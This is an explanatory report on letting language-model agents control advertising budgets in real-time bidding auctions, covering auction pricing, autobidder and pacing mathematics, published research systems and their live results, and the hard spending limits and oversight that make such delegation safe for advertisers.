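# Giving language-model agents spending authority in automated auctions: risks, limits and oversight

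## How automated auctions spend a budget, and where a language model fits in

Websites and apps sell much of their advertising space through real-time bidding, in which automated auctions run while a page is loading. Each auction usually covers a single impression, meaning one showing of one advertisement to one person. An advertiser gives software a budget and some instructions. Thousands of times an hour, the software works out what an impression is worth and how much to bid for it.

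Since about 2025, companies have been adding language-model agents on top of these automated systems. These agents are large language models that read data, reason in text and act through software tools over many steps. Some only recommend changes to a campaign. Others hold spending authority, which is permission to commit someone's money without asking them about each commitment. The principal is the person or company whose money the agent spends. The operator runs and configures the agent, and may be the principal, an advertising agency, a software vendor or the platform that sells the advertising.

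The sums are large, though the published figures do not isolate auctions. WARC Media, a research firm, expects advertisers worldwide to spend $1.34 trillion across all media in 2026, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). The *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), which PwC compiles for the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, puts US internet advertising revenue at $294.6 billion in 2025. Of this, $162.4 billion was "programmatic", meaning bought and sold automatically. That was 20.5% more than the year before, and about 90% of all revenue outside search advertising. Wurmser, in *Programmatic Advertising Forecast and Trends H1 2026*, expects US programmatic spending to pass $200 billion in 2026, with most automated purchases going through direct deals. Some of those deals are invitation-only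 auctions, but others fix the price in advance, without bidding. The IAB's programmatic figure also leaves out search advertising, worth $114.2 billion, where advertisers bid for position, so the auctioned total could be higher or lower than $162.4 billion.

### From page load to payment

Suppose a shoe retailer is advertising, and someone opens a recipe page on a phone. The page sends an ad request to an exchange, an online marketplace for impressions. The exchange turns it into a bid request, a short message that describes the ad slot, the page, the device and often the user. Most of the industry uses a common format called OpenRTB for these messages. According to *Real-time bidding*, an explainer from the trade news site PPC Land, a bid request can also include a floor (the lowest acceptable price per thousand impressions), a code for the pricing rule and a deadline in milliseconds.

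The exchange sends the request to many bidders at once. The retailer's bidder belongs to a demand-side platform, a company whose software buys impressions on several exchanges for many advertisers. That software checks which clients' campaigns fit the request, estimates what the impression is worth to them, and returns either a bid with an advertisement attached or an empty bid. The exchange compares the bids that arrived in time and picks a winner, whose advertisement appears on the page. The exchange sends the winning platform a win notice. A separate billing notice records the money as spent, and the platform deducts the price from the retailer's remaining budget.

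Google says all this typically takes around 100 milliseconds on its own exchange. Its developer guide allows bidders between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds to respond, depending on the format and the type of auction, and Google excludes later responses. Amazon's cloud division says most auctions must finish within 200 to 300 milliseconds, PPC Land reports, while MediaPost's *Tech Lab Unveils Framework For Agentic Media Buying* puts the current round trip at 600 to 800 milliseconds. These figures probably cover different parts of the process. The time limit includes network travel, so the bidder has only part of it for its own calculation.

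Nobody can supervise individual purchases at this speed or volume. PubMatic, which runs auctions for publishers, processes about 2.7 trillion bid requests a day, according to PPC Land. A reviewer who looked at one in every billion would still have 2,700 to read each day. Any control a principal wants over a single purchase has to be in place before the auction starts.

### What the winner pays

In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays just above the runner-up's bid. AdExchanger's *Google switches to first-price auction* gives the example of a $7 bid against a $3 bid: the winner pays $3.01. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so the same two bids would cost the winner $7. (Bids are prices per thousand impressions. One impression at $7 costs seven tenths of a cent.)

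Suppose the impression is worth $5 to the retailer, but a faulty estimate leads its software to bid $7. In a second-price auction against a rival bidding $3, the mistake costs nothing, because the retailer pays $3.01, just as it would have with a bid of $5. The retailer loses money only if the rival bids between $5 and $7. Against a $6 bid, for example, it pays $6.01 for an impression worth $5. In a first-price auction, it pays $7 against either rival and loses $2 each time. Even an accurate bid of $5 earns nothing there, because the price equals the impression's value. Buyers in first-price auctions therefore bid less than they think the impression is worth, which is called bid shading. How much less depends on what they expect rivals to bid.

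Display advertising moved from second-price to first-price auctions in 2018 and 2019, according to PPC Land. The change removed a protection for anyone delegating a budget. Rivals' bids limit what an inflated valuation can cost in a second-price auction, whereas a first-price buyer pays the full amount of its overestimate every time it wins.

### What an autobidder computes

The software that produces the bids, called an autobidder, predates language-model agents and already spends money without anyone approving each bid. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, explains that the advertiser supplies a goal and some constraints, such as a daily budget or a maximum average cost per sale, and the autobidder converts them into a bid for every auction.

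The calculation begins by estimating what an impression is worth. If a sale brings the retailer $50 in profit, the chance of a click is 0.5%, and the chance that a click leads to a sale is 2%, one impression is worth $50 × 0.005 × 0.02, or half a cent, which is $5 per thousand impressions. Machine-learning models estimate the two probabilities for each impression.

With unlimited money, and in second-price auctions, the retailer could simply bid this value each time. A budget complicates matters, because money that goes on a mediocre impression in the morning is missing when a good one comes up in the evening. Write *v* for the value of an impression, *p* for its price and *B* for the budget. The autobidder has to pick the impressions that make the total of *v* − *p* as large as possible while the total of *p* stays within *B*. For second-price auctions, Aggarwal and colleagues derive a single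 formula for the best bid *b*:

*b* = *v* / (1 + α)

Here α is the extra profit that one more dollar of budget would bring, so it measures how scarce the budget is. If α is 0.25, the retailer bids $4 for an impression worth $5. The factor 1/(1 + α), here 0.8, is the pacing multiplier, and it applies to every auction. Adding a target for return on spend changes the multiplier, but the bid is still the value times one number. Nobody knows α in advance, so the autobidder keeps correcting the multiplier as it spends the budget.

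In first-price auctions, the best bid is a non-linear function of the value rather than a fixed proportion of it, and finding that bid requires forecasting what rivals will bid.

### What a language model adds

An autobidder bids toward the target it is given. It cannot detect that the $50 profit figure is out of date, that the shoes are out of stock, or that the client asked for new customers in the brief. A language-model agent can read the brief, the stock list and last week's results, and then change the target, the audience or the split of money between campaigns. It makes these changes by calling other software. According to *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026), much of the advertising industry has adopted the Model Context Protocol for this, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to outside tools.

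Researchers have also tried letting the model place the bids. *AIGB-R1* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Renmin University and the Chinese retail group Alibaba, explains why this is difficult. A language model handles numbers as pieces of text, which reduces precision and sometimes produces invented figures. It is also slow, and a model small enough to answer in time plans much less well.

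Their design splits the work by timescale. Before a bidding period begins, a large model looks at the advertiser's budget, cost target and past results and writes a short strategy, covering for instance how much risk to take. The strategy stays fixed throughout the period. At each step, a much lighter model reads the strategy and the latest spending figures and adjusts the bidding parameters, which a formula like the one above turns into individual bids. The system beat earlier bidding methods on a large public dataset, which is encouraging, but this was not a test with real money. *LBM* (2026), which similarly separates a reasoning module from an acting module, supports the point about numbers, because models that received figures and gave bids purely as text did worse than models with extra layers for taking numbers in directly.

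Cost also favours using language models for campaign-level work rather than for individual bids. In the opinion piece *AdCP And The Math Of Agentic AI*, Ross, the technology chief of an ad-tech company, calculates that passing one 500-word web page through a commercial model at $1 per million tokens costs about $0.65 per thousand impressions. The buyer pays this for every impression it considers, including the ones it loses, so a bidder that wins one auction in ten would spend $6.50 on analysis for each thousand impressions it bought, more than a $4 bid for the impressions themselves. A few hundred model calls per campaign, by contrast, cost very little compared with the labour they replace. Ross expects the boundary between the two uses to shift as models get cheaper, and it surely will.

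Cheaper models still have to meet the auction's deadline. Exchanges have started to run outside companies' software inside their own data centres because sending data across the network takes too long for an auction, PPC Land explains. This saves travel time but still leaves no time for slow reasoning. The first buyer's platform to run its bidder inside an exchange, in April 2026, has an execution window of under five milliseconds, PPC Land reports.

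People who disagree about much else in agentic advertising tend to agree on where a language model belongs. PPC Land's *Ad industry veterans explain why AdCP isn't competing with real-time bidding* reports that Brian O'Kelley, who founded the ad exchange AppNexus, would have agents answer the portfolio manager's question, "how much should I allocate?", rather than the trader's question of what an impression is worth. His current company, Scope3, helped launch a protocol for this, so he has a stake in the view. William Cichowski, a machine-learning engineer who is sceptical of such protocols, reaches a compatible conclusion in The Current. He argues that when the objective is already clear, having an agent reason through real-time purchases adds cost and risk and loses precision.

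Even when the model doesn't bid in individual auctions, its mistakes can be expensive because one setting affects many bids. If the autobidder overbids once by $2 per thousand impressions, the retailer loses a fifth of a cent. If the agent mistakenly raises the profit per sale from $50 to $70, every valuation of $5 per thousand impressions becomes $7. A retailer that bids its full valuation in first-price auctions and wins 100,000 impressions an hour then overpays by $200 an hour until someone corrects the setting.

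In securities and crypto trading, fast software also places orders within settings that someone chose earlier, and IAB's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.4* (2016) compares real-time bidding to financial markets. Computing capacity may be sold in a similar way. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users of a busy language model bid for faster service, with an autobidder that multiplies each request's value by a pacing multiplier so that the user's budget lasts. Trading differs from advertising in a way that matters for safety. A trader can resell a bad purchase, which an advertiser cannot do with an impression, but a trader using borrowed money can lose more than the original stake, while an advertiser ordinarily cannot lose more than the budget.

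### Three grades of delegation

An agent's effect on a budget depends on which actions it may take without a person's approval. At the lowest level of authority, the agent only makes recommendations. For example, it might propose raising the retailer's daily budget from $10,000 to $12,000, but the budget stays the same until a person accepts the change.

The next grade lets the agent set parameters within a range. The retailer might allow it to move the daily budget anywhere between $8,000 and $12,000 and the target cost per sale between $45 and $50. The agent makes each change without approval, and the autobidder does the buying. This is the first grade at which the agent has spending authority, because it can decide whether up to $4,000 a day is spent.

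At the highest grade, the agent commits money itself by opening a new campaign, accepting a publisher's price for a block of impressions, or moving funds to a platform the retailer has never used. An overall spending limit may still apply, but no person has chosen the purchase or the settings that led to it.

The OECD published a related scale in February 2026, which Rijo summarizes. At its four levels, the system recommends and a human decides, proposes an action and proceeds only on approval, acts unless a human intervenes, or acts alone. The first two levels are forms of advising, because a person still accepts every commitment. The other two do not correspond exactly to the higher grades of delegation, because the OECD scale ranks systems by when a human can step in and does not measure how much money an action moves. An agent that acts alone might control a $50 adjustment or an entire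 annual budget. Rijo places nearly every advertising deployment so far in the first two levels, which would mean that most products sold as autonomous buyers are still advisers.

### When spending authority counts as safe

Granting spending authority is safe for the person whose money is at stake when four conditions all hold.

1. The largest possible loss has a ceiling, and the principal can afford to lose that much. The ceiling has to come from a hard limit, one that software outside the agent's control enforces.
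2. The agent serves the principal's aim. For the retailer this means profitable sales, which can come apart from the clicks or sign-ups that the software counts.
3. Someone finds errors in time to stop them from using up most of the money.
4. Someone answers for the result: an identifiable person or company has to explain what happened and, where it went wrong, put it right.

A daily ceiling limits only one day's loss, so the possible loss grows with the time between checks. With a $12,000 ceiling, an account left unchecked from Saturday morning to Monday morning could lose $24,000. A low ceiling also doesn't make the spending useful to the principal, since an agent limited to $50 a day could spend all of it on clicks from automated traffic. Responsibility becomes harder to assign as more companies stand between the principal and the auction. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the autobidder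 may belong to the advertising platform itself, in which case the platform both sets the retailer's bids and collects the money.

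## Choosing which decisions the agent makes

An operator can connect a language model to a bidding system at several points. The model might set the pacing multiplier, correct one that other software has calculated, or set a range that other software has to stay inside. It might instead only divide the budget between periods or campaigns. Researchers have built versions of all of these, and in their tests the results depend far more on which decision the model makes than on which model they use.

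### Correcting a conventional bid

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAgent*, built a system in which the language model corrects a conventional strategy. They divide the day into 24 hourly steps. In each step:

1. A prediction model estimates how likely each impression is to get a click. This serves as the impression's value.
2. A conventional strategy, using data from past auctions, supplies a pacing multiplier, here called the base factor.
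3. The language model reads the state of the campaign, such as the remaining budget and recent prices, along with summaries of its earlier decisions and their results. It writes out the options and their risks.
4. In a second call, the model picks an adjustment *a* between −0.5 and 0.5 and gives a reason.
5. Ordinary software calculates every bid in that hour:

*bid* = *value* × *base factor* × (1 + *a*)

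At the end of the day the model reviews its decisions and stores the review for later use.

Suppose a thousand impressions are worth $5 to the shoe retailer and the base factor is 0.8, so the conventional bid is $4. If the model picks an adjustment of 0.15, the bid becomes $5 × 0.8 × 1.15, or $4.60. The model can only move the bid between $2 and $6.

The highest bid is more than the impression is worth. The range limits how far the model can depart from the conventional strategy, but it doesn't keep the bid below the impression's value. With this range, the model can overbid whenever the base factor is above two thirds. To prevent this, the operator also needs to cap the base factor times (1 + *a*) at 1.

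Cai and colleagues tested the system on records of nine advertising campaigns from 2013, released by the Chinese company iPinYou. At the largest of three budgets, it won 2,281 clicks, compared with 2,275 for the best rival, DiffBid, which uses no language model. At the two smaller budgets, it led by five clicks and two clicks.

These leads are too small to rank the methods. The comparison gives a single figure for each and doesn't show how much results vary between runs. In it, the system also uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did best of six language models at the largest budget. With any of the other five, the system would have finished behind DiffBid at that budget.

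A more reliable result is that all six models improved on the conventional strategy they were correcting, at every budget. That strategy used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the factor that would have worked best on past auctions. The base strategy mattered more than the correction, though. When a much cruder rule supplied the base factor, the corrected system won only 1,796 clicks, compared with the 2,211 that linear programming won alone at the largest budget.

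Cai and colleagues also removed the conventional strategy and had the model choose the whole factor. Clicks fell from 796 to 227 at the smallest budget and from 2,265 to 1,796 at the largest, a much smaller proportional drop. A tight budget probably magnifies mistakes because each overpriced impression uses up a larger share of the money. Even a narrow correction can reduce clicks. In another version, the model corrected the conventional factor without writing out its options, and it won 2,194 clicks at the largest budget, 17 fewer than the conventional strategy alone.

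The unaided test used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to what current models could manage. The test procedure also never allowed a bid above the remaining budget, so no version could overspend. The click counts are therefore evidence of how well each version bid, but not of whether the model would respect a budget. Ten advertising experts rated the model's stated reasons favourably, but their ratings do not measure how well it spends.

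### Separating reasoning from arithmetic

Better models may close much of the gap, but some of it comes from turning numbers into words. Zhu, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding*. They described the state of a campaign in text, for example as having 80% of its budget left and a "high" predicted value, and encoded the text with a small language model. Predictions from the encoding accounted for 12% of the variation in past bidding decisions, compared with 88% for predictions from the original numbers.

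Combining text and numbers raised the figure to 88.6%, but only with a method that learned when to use the text. Simply joining them gave 85%, worse than the numbers alone. The comparison is a little unfair to language models, because replacing a number with a word like "high" loses precision before the model reads it. But an operator who gives a model verbal summaries of a campaign loses the same precision.

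Most recent designs share a test that makes such differences easier to measure. *AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) describes this test, a simulated advertising market based on data from Alibaba in which 48 automated bidders compete over 48 time steps, by default under second-price rules. The usual score is the number of conversions (sales or other actions the advertiser wants), reduced if their average cost exceeds the advertiser's target. The studies below use a version in which exceeding the target by 10% multiplies the score by (1/1.1)², a reduction of about 17%. Overspending the budget is impossible here too, because the simulator ignores any bid the advertiser cannot afford.

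On this benchmark, *LBM* divides the bidding decision between two models. The first, with 3 billion parameters, uses the last few time steps to generate a short argument for raising or lowering bids. The second, a sixth of the size, takes this text and the raw figures and produces the adjustment in 63 milliseconds. The first model needs about 2.5 seconds, but it runs before the step begins, so it doesn't delay the decision.

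The pair won 382 conversions, while a single language model working only in text won 289. The single model left about a quarter of the budget unused and paid 12% less per conversion than the target allowed, which means it bid too low. Someone who gives a model the whole bidding decision should therefore watch for campaigns that hardly run, as well as for overspending.

A larger reasoning model brought no improvement. Before specialized training, the system won 376 conversions with the 3-billion-parameter model and 374 with a model ten times the size. In this design, the reasoning model mostly has to get the direction right, and a small model seems good enough at that.

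Another experiment indicates how much damage bad reasoning could do. When the system always received advice to raise its bids, it won 368 conversions and exceeded its cost target by 2.8%. When the advice was always to lower them, it won 373 and stayed 7.6% below the target. These losses are small given that the advice never changed. The acting model still receives the figures, which presumably limits how far it follows bad advice. However, the team tested the system only offline, in a simulator.

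### Setting bounds for other bidders

Another team at Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company behind much of this work, has used a language model on live campaigns. *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three layers that run at different speeds.

The top layer is GPT-4o, now an old model, which runs once an hour. It reads a campaign summary and the three most similar situations from its records, writes a diagnosis, and then chooses settings for the layers below. These settings include the lowest and highest permitted bids, the pace of spending and how freely the middle layer may experiment.

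The middle layer is a learning algorithm with no language model in it. Every two minutes it chooses which of five to ten bidding programs to use, based on how each has performed in similar conditions. Some are simple feedback controllers that raise or lower bids as costs drift from the target, and others are neural networks trained on past auctions.

In the bottom layer, the chosen program calculates a bid for each auction. If the bid falls outside the permitted range, the software clips it, meaning it moves the bid to the nearest end of that range. During live operation, the system learns which existing program to choose, so it never has to experiment with arbitrary bids.

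The bid bounds are multiples of the advertiser's target cost. Suppose the retailer wants to pay at most $50 per sale and the model sets bounds of 0.8 and 1.2. The programs may bid between $40 and $60 per expected sale. If one proposes $70, the upper bound reduces it to $60. A second limit typically keeps each bid within 20% of the previous one, so if the last bid was $45, the final bid is $54.

Software also checks the model's settings. If they are malformed or break the rules, it prompts the model again, up to three times, and then returns to the last valid settings. The model cannot change the permitted ranges, but they are wide. The upper bound can reach three times the target, which would allow bids of $150 per expected sale for a retailer who asked to pay $50. The software checks only the settings' form and range, so the last valid settings could be an hour old and wrong for the current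 market.

Clipping limits the price of each bid but not the number of purchases, so a campaign can still exceed its budget. Wu and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that clipping guarantees that every bid meets the campaign's constraints, including its budget. At a maximum price of $5 per thousand impressions, the retailer could spend $5,000 on a million impressions or $50,000 on ten million without any bid exceeding the limit. To stop at $10,000, the system needs software that tracks total spending and blocks further bids.

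The order of the two clips causes a smaller problem. Suppose the current bid is $150 per expected sale and the model responds to bad results by lowering the ceiling to $50. The first clip reduces the next bid to $50, but the second allows a drop of only 20% from the current bid, so it raises the next bid to $120. Under the published formula, the bid takes five steps to reach the new ceiling, so a rule that smooths ordinary changes should not apply to an emergency cut.

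### What each layer contributes

Wu and colleagues tested their system on AuctionNet by removing one component at a time. The full system scored 338.2. Removing the middle layer's choice between bidding programs lowered the score to 302.0, the largest drop from removing any one component. Removing the language model lowered the score to 314.2. Replacing the language model with a small conventional neural network gave a score of 322.0, which recovered about a third of that loss.

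The system also adds retrained versions of its bidding programs to the pool as it runs, so the set of bidders that someone approved at the start changes. Leaving out the retrained versions lowered the score by only 2.5%, which seems worth accepting in order to know exactly which programs can spend the money.

The scores need some caution because the team ran 30 trials of each configuration and averaged only the best five. The ranking may still hold if they treated the rival methods the same way. But the averages leave out the bad runs, and someone deciding whether to delegate a budget needs to know how bad those were.

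Other designs can also be compared with and without their language models. The table shows clicks at the largest budget for Cai and colleagues' system, run with Llama 3 8B, and AuctionNet scores for the rest. The teams ran their tests differently, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | What the language model provides | Without it | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Hourly correction to the bid factor | 2,211 | 2,265 | 2.4% |
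| Dou and colleagues | Written strategy for each bidding period | 367 | 385 | 4.9% |
| *LBM* | Written reasoning before each time step | 328 | 348 | 6.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Hourly bid bounds and other settings | 314.2 | 338.2 | 7.6% |

For *LBM*, the figure without written reasoning comes from a closely related bidder, so that gain is less exact than the others.

Part of the gain comes from training the components together. Dou and colleagues found that a language model with no special training raised their score only from 367 to 371, and that reaching 385 required training the planner and the bidder jointly. In the same comparison, *LBM* scored 348, below four bidders that use no language model and scored between 359 and 376. An advertiser who mainly wants better bids may not need a language model.

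These tests leave out much of what a language model could contribute, however. Su and colleagues assume that the estimated chances of a click and a sale are accurate. Their simulated market has no outdated profit figures, out-of-stock products or misread briefs, so the tests cannot measure whether a model would notice such problems or cause them. The benchmark therefore covers the part of the job where conventional software is strongest. Because it uses second-price rules, it probably also understates the cost of overbidding.

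### The live test

In December 2025 Wu and colleagues compared their system with an advertising platform's existing bidder, which had been refined for more than three years. They started with 5% of advertisements, moved to 20% after a week and to all of them a week later. Their main results come from the second week, which covered 4,982 campaigns.

The share of campaigns that stayed within their target cost, weighted by spending, rose from 90.0% to 93.2%. The total value of conversions rose by 8.1%, from $18.5 million to $20.0 million, and the return on each dollar spent rose from $2.15 to $2.22. These results are much better evidence than a simulator score because the campaigns faced real competitors and real customers. But they don't isolate the effect of the language model, because the new system also added the middle layer and the pool of bidding programs, and either could account for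 much of the improvement.

Campaigns also used more of their budgets, 97.8% compared with 94.2%. Wu and colleagues count this as a benefit because it eliminates "underspend waste". The platform gains because it collects the money, but an advertiser gains only if the extra spending buys something worth more than it costs. That may have happened here, since the average return per dollar also rose. It rose by only 3.3%, however, so around half of the 8.1% gain in value came from spending more. Retailers reading such results should ask for the return on the additional spending, preferably measured in profit rather than in a value the platform calculates.

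The published spending figures are inconsistent. Wu and colleagues define return as conversion value divided by total spending, so a conversion value of $20.0 million and a return of 2.22 imply that the new system spent about $9.0 million. Yet they put the week's budget at $8.7 million, and if campaigns used 97.8% of that, they spent $8.5 million. The old system's figures have a similar gap, with $8.6 million by one calculation and $8.2 million by the other. It therefore seems more likely that the team counted spending or value inconsistently than that the new system overspent. Still, the results don't establish that it kept to its budget, which is among the first things a principal would want to know.

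Another figure is off by much more. Wu and colleagues argue that the language model is cheap to run by comparing its cost with daily budgets of $5,000 to $50,000, but a budget of $8.7 million across 4,982 campaigns for seven days comes to about $250 per campaign per day. The argument still holds, since the model costs only eight cents per campaign per day.

The team reports that the return in the final stage was 3.5% higher than the old system's. By then the new system was handling all advertisements, and the team describes no group of campaigns that stayed on the old one, so a change in the market could have produced the difference. The same doubt applies to the reported 4.9% gain for 623 new campaigns, which had no past data.

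The team found that the system handled campaigns with fewer than three conversions a day badly. These made up 2.8% of the total, and the system returns them to a more conservative conventional bidder. Small advertisers are more likely than large ones to have such campaigns, so a good average result may not apply to them.

### Giving the model larger decisions

A language model can also decide how to divide a budget. In *DARA* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026), language models split a fixed budget between time periods for advertisers with too little past data to train a conventional system. One model drafts a split from a few earlier examples, and a second revises the split as it learns what extra spending brings in each period. The researchers first tried a single model for both jobs, but its performance reached a ceiling. The two-model system outperformed earlier methods in environments built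 from real and from synthetic data.

This gives the model more authority than a 50% correction does, because it could put nearly all the money into one bad period. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the parts within the total, but the model might not follow it. A live version would need software that adds up the amounts and rejects any plan that exceeds the budget.

Current models may be better suited to choosing between campaigns than the older experiments suggest. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for testing models in business roles, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped two campaigns and cut the remaining one to $2 a day after its advertising lost money. The reduced campaign then earned $151.82 after advertising costs. This is a single episode involving small sums, and another model that could also see how its campaigns were performing did not adapt in the same way. But stopping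 a losing campaign requires sensible judgement about a few figures, not the precision needed to set a bid factor.

### What narrow authority buys and costs

Narrow authority makes the model's mistakes smaller and easier to study beforehand. If the model can only choose an adjustment between −0.5 and 0.5, the operator can test both extremes on past auctions and see what they would have cost, without calling the model. The system can also keep running if a call to the model fails, because software can set the adjustment to zero and continue with the conventional strategy.

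Limiting the model's corrections is a drawback when the conventional strategy is badly wrong. Suppose the retailer runs out of shoes. The right bid is now zero, but a model limited to a 50% correction can only reduce the $4 bid to $2. Even if it interprets the stock report correctly, it cannot stop the campaign, so the retailer keeps buying useless impressions, though fewer of them. If a narrow grant of authority prevents the model from acting on what it reads in a brief or a stock list, there is much less reason to use a language model.

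The range can allow larger reductions than increases. An advertiser usually loses less from an unnecessary reduction than from an unnecessary increase, because the money stays in the account. The main exceptions are short selling seasons, when a mistaken pause could cost more in lost sales than a day of bad bids. None of these studies tests an uneven range, but the retailer could let the agent pause any campaign, notifying a person when it does, and raise the conventional bid by no more than 25%. With a base factor of 0.8, the conventional bid for an impression worth $5 is $4, so the agent could bid anything from nothing to $5. Separate software would still have to cap the day's total spending.

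## Making the budget last

A cap on total spending stops a campaign from exceeding its budget, but a campaign can stay under the cap and still waste much of the money by spending it too early. Suppose the shoe retailer has $6,000 for 24 hours and enters 6,000 second-price auctions an hour. In each one, the impression is equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to $1, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. (Real display impressions are worth far less, but round numbers keep the arithmetic simple.)

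If the retailer bids its full value every time, it wins half the auctions at an average price of 33 cents. It spends $1,000 an hour, and the money runs out after six hours. By then it has won impressions worth $12,000.

If the agent bids half of what each impression is worth to it, it wins a quarter of the auctions at an average price of 17 cents. It spends $250 an hour, so the budget lasts all day and buys impressions worth $24,000. Both approaches spend $6,000, but when the agent bids full value, it buys many impressions for nearly as much as they are worth and has no money left for bargains in the remaining 18 hours.

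### Why one multiplier is enough

Here the retailer wants to maximize the total value of the impressions it wins, without exceeding its budget or bidding more than an impression's value *v*.

In a second-price auction, the price *p* is the highest rival bid. A retailer that values an impression at *v* and bids *m* × *v*, where *m* is its pacing multiplier, wins whenever *p* is below *m* × *v*. This happens when the impression offers more than 1/*m* dollars of value per dollar spent. With a multiplier of 0.5, the retailer buys every impression that offers more than $2 of value per dollar, and no others.

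Suppose the agent bids the full value of each impression in the morning (a multiplier of 1) and 40% of it in the evening (a multiplier of 0.4). Its least useful morning dollars buy about $1 of value each, while in the evening it turns down some impressions that offer more than $2 of value per dollar. Moving money from morning to evening wins more value for the same total spending until the two multipliers are equal. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* that the best policy is to use the largest multiplier, up to 1, that the budget allows. This holds whether the advertiser wants the most value or the most profit.

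Advertising platforms commonly use a single multiplier in first-price auctions too, although *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) confirms that it is not the best strategy there.

With a steady multiplier, spending rises and falls with the number of auctions. Suppose the retailer's day has 12 quiet hours with 3,000 auctions each and 12 busy hours with 9,000 each. A multiplier of 0.5 spends $125 in each quiet hour and $375 in each busy one, and still wins $24,000 of value. Spending $250 every hour instead would require a multiplier of 0.71 in the quiet hours and 0.41 in the busy ones, and would win about 3.4% less value. Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues report in *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* that, for this reason, platforms commonly learn a target spending plan from past data and then run a controller that follows it.

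### Correcting the multiplier

An autobidder that starts with the wrong multiplier wastes money until it corrects the error. The table shows what happens if the retailer starts at a multiplier of 1 and later switches to the best one for its remaining budget and time.

| Hours at full bids before the correction | Value won in the day | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $24,000 | none |
| 1 | $23,448 | 2.3% |
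| 3 | $21,875 | 8.9% |
| 5 | $18,718 | 22.0% |
| 6 (budget gone) | $12,000 | 50.0% |

After one hour the retailer has $5,000 for the remaining 23 hours, so it has to lower the multiplier to about 0.47 rather than 0.5. The loss is small, but waiting five hours makes it nearly ten times as large, and the sixth hour alone adds more than the first five combined. A bad starting multiplier therefore matters much less than how quickly the system detects it. Detection is easy in this example because after one minute the retailer has spent about $17 instead of the planned $4.

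Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, introduced a rule that makes such corrections after every auction. The autobidder uses the earlier bid formula, *v* / (1 + α), with a running estimate *μ* in place of the unknown α, and never bids more than what remains of the budget. Once it knows what it paid, it updates the estimate:

*new μ* = *μ* + *ε* × (*z* − *ρ*)

Here *z* is what the retailer paid, or zero if it lost. The target *ρ* is the budget divided by the number of auctions, or the average the retailer can spend per auction, including those it loses. The step size *ε* sets how much each result changes later bids. Software keeps *μ* between zero and a chosen maximum. The lower limit ensures that the bid never exceeds the value.

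In the example, *ρ* is about 4.2 cents. If the retailer pays 40 cents for an impression, *μ* rises by *ε* × 0.358, which lowers its next bids. If it loses the auction, *μ* falls by *ε* × 0.042, which raises them. With *ε* at 0.01, the multiplier drops from 1 to 0.55 in about 27 minutes on average. With *ε* at 1, the correction is much faster, but a single 40-cent purchase would cut a correct multiplier from 0.50 to 0.42.

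The rule comes with a proof that limits how early the budget can run out, whatever happens to values and prices. That limit depends heavily on the step size, *ε*. With the example's numbers, the formula from Gaitonde and colleagues guarantees that the money runs out no more than 55 minutes before the end of the day if *ε* is 0.1. If *ε* is 0.01, the proof does not rule out the money running out more than nine hours early. That is a worst case, and an ordinary day would go far better, but an operator who wants the guarantee needs to calculate it for the actual settings.

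Balseiro and Gur also proved that the rule's results approach the best possible as the number of auctions grows, provided that rivals' bids follow the same pattern throughout. Regret, the usual measure, is the gap between what the rule earns and what the best policy would have earned with hindsight. Under some technical assumptions, regret grows with the square root of the number of auctions. With a hundred times as many auctions, total regret is about ten times as large, so regret per auction falls to about a tenth. Harris and colleagues proved a similar result for their proposed auctions of computing capacity, using a step size that shrinks as the number of auctions grows.

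Gaitonde and colleagues prove a weaker bound for a wider group of auctions that includes first-price ones. Their bound on regret, measured against the best single multiplier, grows with the number of auctions to the power of three quarters. In simulations based on data from Microsoft's Bing, where all the bidders were learning at once, regret grew more slowly, at a power below three fifths.

No such guarantee is possible against the best policy in hindsight if values and prices can change arbitrarily. Researchers call this difficulty the spend-or-save dilemma. The right bid in the morning depends on whether the afternoon's impressions will be better or worse, and the bidder may be unable to predict that from the morning's payments. Pacing can also become unstable in a market with steady demand. According to *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026), this may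 happen when one advertiser keeps winning by a wide margin. This is probably because lowering the advertiser's bid saves nothing until it falls below its rivals' bids, at which point the advertiser abruptly stops winning.

### Skipping auctions and following a plan

Throttling makes a budget last without changing any bids. The advertiser enters only some auctions and bids its full value in those. Chen, Wang and colleagues report in *Dynamic Budget Throttling in Repeated Second-Price Auctions* that Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Yahoo have all used it.

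If the retailer in the example enters one auction in four, it spends $250 an hour and its budget lasts all day. It still wins $12,000 of value, the same as when it spent everything in six hours, because throttling spreads the purchases out without making them cheaper. Picking the most valuable impressions wouldn't help here either, because at full bids a win costs half its value on average, however valuable the impression is.

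Chen and colleagues prove that this disadvantage is general. When values and prices follow stable patterns, throttling usually loses to pacing by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of auctions, so more data doesn't close the gap. But if values can change arbitrarily while rival bids stay stable, throttling does as well as any strategy can in the long run.

Throttling also suits advertisers who don't allow a platform to alter their bids, and those who want to try a new audience with a small budget. For the second group, pacing might lower bids so far that they never win and learn nothing about the audience. With throttling, they still win occasionally at a competitive bid, so an agent exploring a new market might reasonably choose it.

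Many production systems use feedback controllers, which compare spending with a plan and adjust the bid to close the gap. *Media Trading with Censored Auction Prices* (2026) describes a common type, the proportional-integral-derivative controller, which responds to the current gap, the gap accumulated so far and how fast the gap is changing. If the retailer has $3,600 left at noon and planned to have $3,000 left, the controller raises the bid.

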